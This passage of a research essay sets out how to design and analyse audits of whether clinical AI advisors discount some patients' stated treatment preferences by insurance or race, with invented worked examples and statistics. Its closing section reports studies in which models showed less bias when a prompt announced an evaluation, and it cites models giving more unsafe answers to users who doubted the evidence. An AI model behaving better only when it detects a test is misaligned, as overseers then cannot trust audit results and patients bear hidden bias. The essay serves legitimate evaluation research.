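The practical effect depends on how often such language appears in the text a model reads. In the 13 million notes, explicit doubt appeared in about 1.1% of notes on Black patients and 0.7% of notes on white patients. But an AI advisor may read a patient's whole record. If terms expressing doubt were scattered at random, a model that read 20 notes per patient would find at least one in about one in five Black patients' records and one in seven white patients' records. Because clinicians copy text from earlier notes and some patients are doubted repeatedly,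 the terms probably affect fewer patients than this estimate, but affect those patients more heavily.

### Testing how the preference is recorded

An experiment that gives a model identical words from two patients measures only what the model adds. That is the right way to find out whether the model itself discounts one patient's preference, but it misses any discount that is already in the note. An example with invented numbers shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a model moves its recommendation two points when a note records that the patient "prefers" a gentler treatment and one point when the patient "insists on" it, whoever the patient is. Suppose also that clinicians write "insists on" for 10% of privately insured patients and 30% of patients on Medicaid who express this wish. The average movements are then:

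private insurance: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points

Medicaid: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 points

A test with identical words would correctly show that the model doesn't give a preference less weight when the patient is on Medicaid. In practice, its advice would still move 0.2 points less on average for these patients, because clinicians use the weaker wording 20 percentage points more often for them, and that wording reduces the movement by one point (0.20 × 1 = 0.2).

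A researcher could measure the effect of the wording by taking a test that crosses preference with identity and also varying how the note records the patient's wish, while keeping the wish and the clinical facts the same. For the woman with the torn cartilage, the versions could be "does not want surgery", "declined surgery", "refuses surgery" and "claims she was told surgery is optional". Each version would appear with each identity cue, which would also show whether the same doubtful wording harms a patient on Medicaid more than a privately insured one. The cirrhosis notes in *Artificial Intolerance* already include a suitable pair, in which the patient "prefers not to take a beta blocker" in one note and "refuses to take" it in the other. However, none of the treatment plans mentioned the beta blocker, so the experiment could not show whether the models followed his wish.

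The arm also needs notes with no stated preference, to show whether doubtful wording changes what the model recommends by default. In those notes, the researcher could cast doubt on another statement, for example by changing "her knee pain began in March" to "she claims her knee pain began in March". Adding "does not want surgery" to both versions would then show whether doubt about one statement makes the model less responsive to a plainly recorded wish. A separate comparison would change only the wording of the wish.

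A single score for how aggressive the treatment is could be misleading here. The phrase "refuses surgery" might make a model more likely to drop the operation, because a refusal is binding, and less likely to offer physiotherapy or a follow-up visit, because the patient sounds difficult. Researchers should therefore record separately whether the model respects the refusal and what other care it offers.

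This arm would measure the effect of each wording, but not how often clinicians use it for different patients. To find that out, researchers would need to compare recordings of real consultations with the resulting notes. Zhou and colleagues propose tracing stigmatising terms this way, from the recording through the AI draft to the signed note, and the same method would work for patients' wishes. To study the scribe alone, a researcher could have actors with different accents and dialects say "I don't want surgery" in otherwise identical consultations, then check whether each draft still contains the refusal.

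## How to build a test that crosses preference with identity

To find out whether an AI advisor gives some patients' wishes less weight, a researcher has to vary what the patient wants and who the patient appears to be, independently of each other, while keeping everything else the same. Existing studies contain most of what this test needs. McDarby, Mroz and colleagues (2024) came close to combining these elements in *Examining Age Bias in ChatGPT Responses to User Questions About Decision-Making*. They gave ChatGPT a case of advanced cancer in versions that differed in age, race, ethnicity and insurance, and ended every version with "Should I look for other treatments or focus on my quality of life?" None of the patients said which answer they hoped for. If some had stated a wish for more treatment and others a wish for less, the study could have measured whether ChatGPT gave those wishes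 less weight for some patients than for others.

### Decisions that leave room for values

A stated preference should change the advice only when more than one treatment is medically reasonable. Cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate is a common example. Doctors can monitor it, remove the prostate or use radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice as weighing benefits against harms. AUANews, a publication of the American Urological Association, called the decision "preference sensitive" in 2022.

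The mildest cases make a poor test. The American Urological Association (AUA) tells clinicians to recommend active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses) as the preferred option for low-risk cancer, and most patients choose it. In *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance*, 82.9% of 852 men with low-risk cancer chose surveillance, although the share ranged from 38% to 100% between urology units. In *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, which gave Australians hypothetical low-risk results, 87% of men and 81% of women preferred conservative management. If an advisor already recommends surveillance to everyone, a patient who asks for less treatment can hardly change the advice, whatever their insurance. With intermediate-risk cancer, a patient's preference has more room to shift the advice toward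 either more or less treatment.

Knee replacement for arthritis is also suitable, since a patient can reasonably choose the operation or carry on with exercise and injections. So is late-line chemotherapy (another course after earlier ones have stopped working), where the alternative is comfort care. A test should draw on several such illnesses so that the result does not depend on how a model handles any one of them.

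Clinicians need to confirm that each case is a close decision. Chandak and colleagues had one physician approve, edit or reject each of 110 candidate cases, and a second physician judge it without seeing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 cases. Even among the 50 that remained, more than 70% of a 25-physician panel favored the same treatment in 26. A sensible rule would be to use only cases in which neither treatment has more than 70% support.

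Even when a case divides doctors, a model may give the same answer every time, since the models in that study nearly always repeated their choices. A researcher can get around this by writing each case in several versions that differ in a single clinical fact, such as how many extra weeks of life the chemotherapy is likely to give. A model will probably recommend comfort care when the gain is two weeks and chemotherapy when it is a year. The researcher finds the point where the recommendation switches, then measures how far a stated preference moves it.

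In an invented example, a model advises two patients, the first privately insured and the second on Medicaid. When neither has stated a preference, it starts recommending chemotherapy once the treatment would add 8 weeks of life. When both ask for less treatment, that threshold rises to 20 weeks for the first patient and 12 for the second. The same preference would then outweigh an additional 12 weeks of life for the first patient and 4 for the second.

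### The crossed design and its formulas

In its simplest form, the test compares two groups, such as patients with private insurance and patients on Medicaid, under three conditions. The patient states no preference, asks for less treatment or asks for more. Each recommendation gets a score from 1 (least intensive) to 5 (most intensive), and Y(g, p) is the average score for group g under preference p. Responsiveness is the distance between the two opposite requests:

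R(g) = Y(g, more) − Y(g, less)

One group serves as the reference, here the privately insured patients. The discount and the relative weight for any other group are:

discount = R(reference) − R(g)

relative weight = R(g) ÷ R(reference)

A discount of 0 and a relative weight of 1 both mean that the advice moves equally far for the two groups. R(g) is negative if a model recommends less treatment to the people who ask for more, whereas Basu's index ignores direction.

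The following scores are invented:

| Patient | No preference | Less treatment | More treatment | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Medicaid | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The discount is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 points, and the relative weight is 1.0 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625, so the Medicaid patient's preferences move the advice about five-eighths as far as the reference patient's. It is best to report both figures, because the ratio can mislead when the advice barely responds to the reference group's preferences. If responsiveness were 0.10 for the reference group and 0.05 for the other, the relative weight would be 0.5, but the difference of 0.05 points would be too small to matter to any patient.

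A regression gives the same answer and also allows for differences between cases:

score = b₀ + b₁(Medicaid) + b₂(less) + b₃(more) + b₄(Medicaid × less) + b₅(Medicaid × more) + case + error

Each word in brackets stands for 1 if it applies to the prompt and 0 if it does not. The "case" term adjusts for the fact that some illnesses call for more treatment than others. In the invented example, the coefficients are:

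| Coefficient | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 3.0 | Default score with private insurance |
| b₁ | −0.3 | Difference in the default for Medicaid |
| b₂ | −0.8 | Effect of asking for less, with private insurance |
| b₃ | +0.8 | Effect of asking for more, with private insurance |
| b₄ | +0.2 | Change in the effect of asking for less, for Medicaid |
| b₅ | −0.4 | Change in the effect of asking for more, for Medicaid |

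The last two are the interaction terms, and the discount is their difference, b₄ − b₅ = 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. An ordinary identity audit estimates only b₁.

When an outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether the model recommends surgery, an interaction can appear or vanish depending on the scale. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. They asked 14 models about cancer treatments, writing as a user whose view either matched the medical evidence or contradicted it, for instance by doubting that mastectomy works. They sent the same five messages either as one conversation or as separate prompts.

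Contradicting the evidence raised the rate of unsafe responses from 8.2% to 21.2% with separate prompts and from 2.2% to 8.1% in conversations. The effect was about twice as large with separate prompts when measured in percentage points (13 compared with 6), but slightly smaller when measured in odds, which roughly tripled with separate prompts and quadrupled in conversations. Kouzy and colleagues tested for an interaction using odds and found none (P = 0.57).

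The same ambiguity would arise if a model by default recommended surgery to 50% of privately insured patients and 85% of patients on Medicaid, because the second figure has less room to rise. Gillani and Baig used a good rule for this problem when they tested whether a doctor's number of reviews changed the effect of the doctor's rating. They treated the interaction as confirmed only if it appeared on both scales.

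### Why each group needs all three conditions

In the invented example, a researcher who tested only the request for less treatment would see final scores of 2.2 and 2.1 and might conclude that the model treats the two patients almost identically. The scores are close only because the Medicaid patient's score started lower and fell less, by 0.6 points compared with 0.8 for the other patient.

Testing only the request for more treatment would mislead in the opposite way. The final scores differ by 0.7 points, but 0.3 points of that gap existed before anyone stated a preference. When change is measured from each patient's own default, the score for the patient on Medicaid moves 75% as far as usual when she asks for less treatment and 50% as far when she asks for more. The overall relative weight is the average of the two, 62.5%, so measuring it requires testing both requests.

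The formula for responsiveness does not use the default score, so the condition with no preference may seem unnecessary. But the formula misses one kind of unequal treatment. Suppose another model gives the patient on Medicaid these invented scores, and treats the privately insured patient as before:

| Patient | No preference | Less treatment | More treatment | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
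| Private insurance | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Medicaid | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The discount is zero, yet the model's answer moves 1.1 points when the patient on Medicaid asks for less treatment and only 0.5 when she asks for more. The model gives more weight to the request that leaves her with less care. A researcher can see this only by comparing each request with the default.

The researcher also has to measure the default separately for each group. Using the privately insured patients' default of 3.0 for everyone would make the first model appear to move 0.9 points when the patient on Medicaid asked for less treatment and 0.1 when she asked for more. The true figures are 0.6 and 0.4.

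### Who the patient appears to be

Every version of the case should include the payer field, because adding a line could change the advice whatever the line contains. The field should read "not recorded" in the baseline and "Medicaid," "private insurance" or "uninsured" in the other versions. Comparing these with the baseline helps to show whether a model gives unusually little weight to the preferences of Medicaid patients or unusually much to those of privately insured patients.

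Researchers should vary race separately from insurance. In the United States, a model may associate Medicaid with Black patients, so a study that varied only insurance could not show whether the model was responding to insurance or race. Testing every combination of the two also shows whether the model gives the preferences of Black patients on Medicaid less weight than the separate effects of race and insurance would predict.

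The test needs several cues for each group, because a single name or phrase can affect the answers for reasons unrelated to the group. For race, these could be a label and at least two names. Young and Matthews paired each name with one from the reference group and compared only within pairs, which makes it easy to trace an odd result to one name. They chose their Hispanic and Asian names without checking what race people would infer from them, and a new study should check this. After the main runs, the researcher can ask each model in a separate conversation to guess the patient's race, income and insurance. If a model cannot infer the trait from a cue, finding no discount for that cue is weak evidence that preferences from that group get equal weight.

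A chatbot conversation has no separate field for a patient's insurance, so the message itself has to mention it. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) placed an identity sentence, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", directly before an unchanged request for advice. "I have Medicaid" and "I have private insurance" would work in the same way. "I have insurance through my job" would not, because it also reveals that the patient is employed.

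Spoken prompts can also change the speaker while keeping the words identical, since actors with different accents can record the same sentence. *MedVoiceBias* (2025), a study of models that process audio, found that four of six models varied their surgery recommendations significantly with the patient's age. One recommended surgery for 85.3% of young patients and 73.5% of elderly ones. A spoken version of the test could include both accent and stated preference.

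### What the patient says

The request for less treatment and the request for more should differ only in direction. Basu's sentences did not quite manage this. One patient said "I prefer fewer burdensome side effects", and the opposite patient wanted to "maximize longevity" even if the burden was high. Wanting to maximise something is stronger than preferring it, which may be part of the reason why the wish for a longer life moved the scores further. Kouzy and colleagues changed only a few key words between their positive and negative messages, such as "effective" and "ineffective". Statements of preference can follow the same pattern:

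| Strength | Less treatment | More treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "If it's a close call, I'd rather have less treatment, even if it means less time." | "If it's a close call, I'd rather have more treatment, even if it means less comfort." |
| Strong | "I'm certain I'd rather have less treatment, even if it means less time." | "I'm certain I'd rather have more treatment, even if it means less comfort." |

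Mild and emphatic versions of a preference are both worth testing, because a model might act on a mild wish from one patient but only on an emphatic wish from another. The second patient would be at a disadvantage even if emphatic wishes changed the advice equally for everyone. Refusals such as "I will not have chemotherapy" belong in a separate arm, because the right response to them is not a matter of degree.

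The patient should still speak in the condition with no preference. Basu's version of that condition had only a bracketed note that the patient had stated no preferences, so the other versions added both a patient's voice and a preference. The aneurysm study described earlier found that a first-person account alone can change the advice. A neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I've been thinking about this and I'd like to know what you recommend", avoids the problem.

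The statement also should not give the model a number or a named treatment to copy. Young and Matthews's pilot had this problem because the case included the patient's own pain rating. They asked four models to assess the pain independently, but two returned the patient's number every time, and the others did so in 83.3% and 60.8% of answers, which left almost no room for a difference between patients to appear. Similarly, if a patient asks for "the least aggressive option" and the prompt asks for an aggressiveness score, the model can answer 1 without changing its advice.

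### How the question reaches the model

Patients and clinicians ask for advice differently, so each case needs a version for each of them. A patient might write that she is 58, that her bowel cancer has grown despite three kinds of chemotherapy, and that she has Medicaid, then state her wish and ask what she should do. A clinician would give the same facts in a note, with the payer on its own line and the patient's wish in quotation marks. The sentence stating her wish must be identical in both versions. If the AI gives that wish less weight only in the clinician's version, this would affect patients who never see the conversation.

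Unlike the prompts in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* and Basu's experiment, the main prompts should contain no advice about fairness or listening to patients, because most real users write neither. Researchers can test such instructions in separate arms. Another arm can state that the patient will pay nothing for any option, which would help show whether the model gives a preference less weight because of cost.

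Listing the possible treatments makes answers easy to compare, but the list can influence those answers. In Gillani and Baig's audit, putting a doctor fifth on a list of five instead of first lowered the doctor's chance of being recommended by 6.2 percentage points, all else equal. Researchers who use a list should therefore shuffle it. They should also ask some questions without a list, because a list keeps the model from leaving out an option that it would have mentioned to someone else.

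A second message can show how the model responds when the patient repeats the wish. After the first answer, every patient who stated a preference would send the same reply: "I've read what you said, and I still feel the same way." Patients in the control condition would send a neutral reply of the same length. The model's first answers will differ, so the conversations will no longer be identical, but the patients' words will still match. Suppose the model follows the privately insured patient's wish at once and follows the other patient's wish only after she repeats it. Scoring only the final advice would miss this discount.

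Kouzy and colleagues found fewer unsafe responses in conversations (5.2%) than with separate prompts (14.7%), but in the study of persistent patients described earlier, advice deteriorated over several turns. A further message can therefore make the advice better or worse. The control condition includes a neutral second message to measure how much the advice changes just because the conversation continues.

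### What to record

Before the test begins, clinicians can rank the treatments for each case by intensity. The researcher can then record which treatment the model recommends, rather than use the model's score for its own recommendation, which is convenient but unreliable. Recording the treatment is easy even when the model answers in ordinary prose. Chandak and colleagues used a second language model to identify the chosen treatment, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on all 50 answers they checked. They avoided a rigid answer format because it might have changed the model's decision.

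The recommended treatment is only part of the advice, so the researcher should record several other things:

| Outcome | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Options omitted | A reasonable treatment that the model mentions to one patient and not to another |
| Persuasion | Arguments against the patient's wish, and whether they are accurate |
| Questions | Whether the model asks what the patient means or what worries them most |
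| Deferral | No recommendation, or only advice to see a doctor |
| Ignored preference | No mention of the wish and no change from the default |
| Fit | A clinician's rating of how well the advice suits the stated wish |

Persuasion needs careful coding because an advisor is right to explain what a patient would give up by stopping chemotherapy. However, if the model explains this to everyone on Medicaid who asks for less treatment but to few of the privately insured patients who do, it is putting more pressure on the Medicaid patients to reconsider.

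Language models can do some of this coding, but judging the quality of advice is harder than identifying the recommended treatment. In the cancer study, an AI judge matched the final human classification in 72.7% of 88 conversations. The human annotators also often disagreed with each other, agreeing on as few as 56.8% of conversations for one part of the scale. Simple categories may be easier, since McDarby's three coders agreed closely when sorting ChatGPT's answers. A reasonable plan is to have people code a random sample from every condition, use an AI judge for the rest, and check whether the judge makes more errors for one group of patients.

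The clinicians and the AI judge who rate the answers should not know who the patient was. Fiscella and colleagues removed racial identifiers from the transcripts of their trial with actors, and the coders did not know the actor's race or the hypotheses. A researcher testing AI advice would remove names and any reference to insurance from the AI's answers. Some answers will still reveal the patient's insurance, for example by recommending a free clinic, so the raters should also guess what insurance the patient has. If they often guess correctly, the blinding has failed.

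Dropping failed answers can create or hide a difference between conditions if failures are more common under one of them. Kouzy and colleagues planned 1,680 conversations and excluded 408 because at least one response had failed or was incomplete. For one version of DeepSeek, only 38 of the planned 120 remained. Young and Matthews counted every invalid answer (70 out of 58,080), tested whether they were more common for some identities, and found that they were not.

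The researcher should count a refusal or deferral as a separate result. They can use the crossed design to compare how often answers contain a definite recommendation, and then to compare which treatments those answers recommend. Suppose a model makes a recommendation to nearly every privately insured patient who asks for less treatment, but tells a third of the Medicaid patients who ask for the same thing to talk to their doctor. The first comparison would reveal this difference, but the second might not.

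### Clinicians as a comparison

If a model gives some patients' preferences less weight, the interpretation depends on whether doctors do the same. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two by giving chatbots published cases that large samples of clinicians had already answered. Researchers could do this with the filmed experiment on pain medication by giving a model written versions of its cases and measuring how much the same requests change its advice. That experiment did not vary insurance, so a test of insurance would need new answers from clinicians.

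A model with no stored memory can answer every version of a case in separate conversations without any record of the others. A clinician who saw the same knee case twice, once with "Medicaid" and once with "private insurance", would immediately guess the purpose of the test, so each clinician should see each case only once. With 12 cases, a clinician could answer two under each of the six combinations of payer and preference, and other clinicians would see the same cases under different combinations.

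The trial with actors used a more realistic but more expensive version of this idea. Elias and colleagues report that each physician's two visits were at least four months apart, and that half the physicians saw the assertive patient first. When the team later asked whether they had noticed an actor, physicians identified an actor in 15% of visits. The team showed each physician patients of only one race because of an ethical concern. That concern mostly disappears in an anonymous online study, so each clinician can see patients from both groups.

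Another arm could test whether clinicians give some patients' preferences less weight after reading AI advice that does so. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 physicians watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about treatment, and then reconsider their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. The patient was either a white man or a Black woman, so the study could not separate the effects of race and sex. In the crossed design, clinicians would recommend treatment to a patient with a stated preference, read the AI's advice, and decide again. If their second answers followed one group's wishes less closely than their first answers did, the advice would have made their decisions less equal.

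Clinicians' own decisions can be compared with the model's, but they can't serve as the standard of correctness, because clinicians may also discount patients' wishes. A separate panel can set that standard by reading the cases with payer and race removed and choosing the treatment that best fits each wish. Suppose the panel's choices averaged 2.2 for patients who want less treatment and 3.8 for those who want more, a responsiveness of 1.6. The model in the first invented example would then have treated the privately insured patient correctly and given the other patient's wishes too little weight. If the panel's averages were 2.5 and 3.5, the correct responsiveness would be 1.0, and the model would have given the privately insured patient's wishes too much weight.

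Recruiting clinicians would probably be the hardest part of the study. Each member of Chandak's panel gave about an hour unpaid, which limited how many physicians the team could recruit. Young and Matthews paid only $14.68 for more than 37,000 model answers, although newer models and longer answers would cost more. With five preference conditions (none, and two strengths in each direction), four payer entries and two kinds of asker, each case has 40 versions. Running every version of thirty cases ten times would require 12,000 first answers per model.

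### Fixing the analysis in advance

A design with this many conditions and outcomes offers many ways to find a discount by chance. Researchers can limit them by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, main outcome and analysis plan before collecting any data, so that readers can tell planned tests from those chosen afterwards. Neither Basu nor Young and Matthews did this, and Young and Matthews say they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They also report that one corrected P value fell from 0.064 to 0.044, below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the underlying data hadn't changed. Adding another model had changed the random numbers their script used for that test, a problem they then fixed.

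Gillani and Baig's audit is a better model. They generated all the prompts once and computed a digital fingerprint of the file so that any later change could be detected. They wrote the analysis plan before examining the main data. They also ran the analysis on simulated answers containing name effects of known size, to check that it found those effects and reported none where none existed. For the crossed design, the simulated data should include one model with a discount of 0.6 points and another with a gap in default recommendations but no discount, because the analysis must be able to tell the two apart.

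The registered plan should name one main result, such as the discount in recommended treatment for patients on Medicaid, averaged over cases and cues. It should also state how the analysis will handle deferrals and failed answers, which model versions the researchers will test, and what they would accept as evidence of equal treatment. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't establish equality, because the study may have been too small. Gillani and Baig decided beforehand to call two groups equal only if the data ruled out a difference of more than 1.5 percentage points. Researchers measuring a discount could require the confidence interval for the relative weight to lie entirely between 0.9 and 1.1 before claiming equal treatment. If the interval ran from 0.6 to 1.2, they would have to report that the test was inconclusive.

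## What can create or hide a difference in the results

Even a well-planned test can wrongly show that a model gives some people's stated preferences less weight, or fail to show it when it is true. The model's answer may have changed by chance, there may be too few cases, the scoring scale may let one group's scores vary less than another's, or the model may have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

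### Answers that change when nothing else does

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of clinical AI agents, language models that handle a case in several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical wording and recorded whether the agent took each of six actions. With their main model, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution about controlled drugs, an action for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so researchers need to measure the floor for each model they test.

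In an early trial with four cases, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 actions. Running the original description again changed 5 of 24. Without the second figure, the first could have passed for evidence of bias. (The team later found that they had reworded one of the original prompts, which may have inflated both counts.)

The noise floor can be subtracted exactly when the outcome is yes or no. Let p and q be the probabilities that the model recommends chemotherapy under two conditions. Two runs of the first prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which works out as:

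disagreement between conditions = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

Here is how this applies to a stated preference, with invented numbers for a single case run many times:

| | Private insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends chemotherapy, no preference stated | 90% | 90% |
| Recommends chemotherapy, patient wants less treatment | 50% | 70% |
| Disagreement between the two conditions | 50% | 34% |
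| Average noise floor | 34% | 30% |
| Remainder after subtraction | 16% | 4% |
| Square root of the remainder | 40 points | 20 points |

After subtraction, the Medicaid patient's preference has half the usual effect, rather than the roughly two-thirds that the raw disagreement rates suggest (34% against 50%). The first two rows show this more simply, with the recommendation rate falling by 20 points for the Medicaid patient and 40 for the other patient.

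Because the formula squares the change in the recommendation rate, small changes also barely affect the disagreement rate. A 10-point change adds only one point, so a result inside the noise floor is no evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the changes. If two patients receive different advice in 40 cases, about 20 should go each way by chance, and a split of 32 to 8 would be hard to explain as noise.

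Noise inflates measures that ignore the direction of a change. Suppose a model ignores preferences and scores every recommendation 2 or 3 at random. Its score would differ from its default by half a point on average, giving 0.125 on Basu's sensitivity index, almost the same as Gemini's 0.130. Basu used a setting that should reduce such variation, so Gemini's changes may well be real, but the index alone cannot show that. Subtracting the average score for "less treatment" from the average for "more treatment" avoids the problem because random changes in both directions cancel out.

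A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave identical answers when a question was repeated, but answers from a model they reached over the internet still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate a difference. A model that would normally recommend chemotherapy to one patient 51% of the time and to another 49% of the time might always recommend it to the first and never to the second. It is better to test the settings that patients and clinicians get, and to average over several runs.

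### How many cases a discount needs

A discount is harder to measure than a difference in default advice because it combines four averages, each with its own error. Take a balanced test with two groups, two preferences and n different cases in each of the four cells. If scores within a cell have a standard deviation of s, each average has a variance of s²/n. The variances add up to 4s²/n, so the standard error of the discount is:

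standard error = 2s ÷ √n

The overall difference between the two groups, averaged over preferences, has a standard error of only s ÷ √n. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.80 standard errors, the multiplier that Young and Matthews also use. With s = 0.8 and a discount of 0.3 points:

n = (2.80 × 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 223 cases per cell

That is 892 cases in total. Detecting an overall difference of the same size would take only 56 cases per cell. Detecting a discount half as large as that overall difference would take 16 times as many. This is one reason a study large enough to find bias in default advice may be far too small to find a discount.

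Using the same cases in every cell greatly reduces the number of cases needed. Each case then gives its own estimate of the discount, and differences in how much treatment each illness warrants cancel out. If those estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 56 cases are enough to detect a discount of 0.3 points. With the thirty cases in the earlier cost estimate, a study could reliably detect a discount of about 0.4 points.

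Matching the cases also prevents an error that Vohra and Ravikiran found in one of their own side experiments. When they reworded the instructions, models seemed to rate job applicants with Black names 0.42 points lower than those with white names, but a scheduling mistake had paired the Black names with weaker applications. The difference nearly disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications.

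Adding a new case reduces the standard error more than running an old one again. Suppose the true discount varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.8, and randomness in the model's answers adds a standard deviation of 1.0 to each measurement. A hundred cases measured once each give a standard error of 0.13. Ten cases measured ten times each give 0.27, and more runs can't bring that below 0.25, because the ten cases may be unusual. A researcher who measured ten cases a hundred times each and counted them as a thousand independent cases would report a standard error of 0.04, about a sixth of the correct figure.

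Results from only a few cases can be misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a noise floor of 13.6% from their first four cases, but 8.7% from sixteen. Young and Matthews used only six cases in part of their study. If each case can favour either patient, there are 64 possible patterns, so even if all six favoured the same patient, the P value would be 2/64, or 0.031. Rerunning those cases could not have lowered it enough to survive correction for seven comparisons.

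### How the scale can change the answer

Whether a preference appears to have less effect for one group can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model recommends surgery to 50% of privately insured patients and 80% of Medicaid patients when they state no preference, and to 73% and 92% when they ask for more treatment. The request raises the rate by 23 percentage points for privately insured patients but only 12 for Medicaid patients. Statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On that scale, the request has the same effect on both groups, an increase of about one unit.

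A preference can also have the same effect on two groups in percentage points but different effects in log-odds. If the rate rose from 80% to 92% in the Medicaid group and from 50% to 62% in the other group, both would rise by 12 percentage points, but the effect in log-odds would be more than twice as large in the Medicaid group.

Percentage points are easier to connect with harm because they measure how many patients receive different advice. Log-odds may better describe how strongly a preference pushes the model when one answer is already close to certain. A researcher can report both, but it is safer to include cases in which the two groups have similar default recommendations, because the two scales then give much more similar results. Both scales also show a discount, whatever the defaults, when the preference changes the advice for one group and has no effect on the other.

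A score from 1 to 5 can create a false discount in a similar way. Suppose a request for less or more treatment moves every patient's score by two points, unless it reaches the end of the scale first. A request for less treatment then moves a patient with a default of 4 to 2, but a patient with a default of 2 only to 1. The preference appears to have half as much effect for the second patient, although the model may have given it full weight. Testing a request for more treatment as well sometimes corrects this, because the first patient can rise by only one point and the second by two, so each moves three points in total. But with defaults of 4 and 3, the two requests would move the first patient three points in total and the second four, a false difference in the other direction.

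A difference can also be hidden when scores are so close to the end of the scale that they have little room to move, as with the models in the pain study that offered nearly everyone an opioid. Before the main test, researchers can run each case without a preference and drop any case in which either group's score is already near 1 or 5.

### Separating a chance finding from a real one, and no finding from no difference

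The full design in the last section compares three payer entries with private insurance, at two strengths of preference and for two kinds of asker, so it tests for 12 possible discounts per model. Even if none were real, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05, and testing ten models would produce about six false discounts. In the pain study, Young and Matthews found 25 significant differences among 1,386 comparisons before correction. That is unremarkable, because 5% of the comparisons would be 69, though their tests were too coarse for 69 to be an exact benchmark.

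The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until a P value is above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits a broad search across many models.

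Correcting for multiple comparisons to a threshold of 0.004 raises the number of cases needed per cell from 223 to about 390. Naming one main result in advance keeps the requirement at 223 for the most important question.

Under the equivalence test proposed earlier, researchers can claim equal treatment only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside a margin, which is the largest difference they would regard as negligible. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models ranked job applicants with Black names lower, and set a margin of 0.067 rank positions. Their first 150 sets of applications gave a difference of 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.090 to 0.134. They had found no bias, but could not rule out a difference larger than the margin. With 750 sets, the 95% interval narrowed to between −0.044 and 0.060, and the equivalence test succeeded.

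Whether results count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin, the largest difference treated as negligible. On the clinician-written pain cases, Young and Matthews could conclude that opioid offers were equivalent within ten percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but within five points in only 170. A researcher who set the margin after seeing those figures could pick one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

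Showing that an advisor gives a preference about the same weight whoever states it can take more data than detecting a discount, meaning less weight for some people. If a preference normally moves the advice by 1.6 points, showing that the relative weight is between 0.9 and 1.1 requires ruling out a discount of more than 0.16 points. With matched cases and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that would take roughly 214 cases even if the true discount were zero, compared with 56 to detect a discount of 0.3 points.

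### When a model recognises the test

None of these calculations helps if a model treats patients equally only when the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. When the researchers began the prompt with an announcement that it was part of an evaluation, the bias shrank for almost every model tested and nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7. Only the announcement changed, so it must have caused the improvement, although these estimation tasks are very different from medical advice.

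Audits of race give weaker evidence of the same effect. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for financial help. The racial gap was $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also told different stories, which made the test harder to spot. Lukk suggests that models behaved better when the test's purpose was obvious. But an equal split is also the natural response to requests that are otherwise identical, and as described earlier, models tie applications that differ only in a hobby.

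Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept the situation the same and changed only how models learned who was involved. Some prompts identified the person with a label such as "Hispanic woman", while others made the model work it out from a logic puzzle. With hard puzzles, decisions against the person's interests rose by 4.4 percentage points, while decisions in their favour rose by only 0.9. Most models solved nearly all the puzzles, so ignorance of the person's identity does not explain the change. Shafiei and colleagues also argue that general distraction does not explain it, because distraction should have increased both about equally. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction, so labels do not always make a model look fairer than it is.

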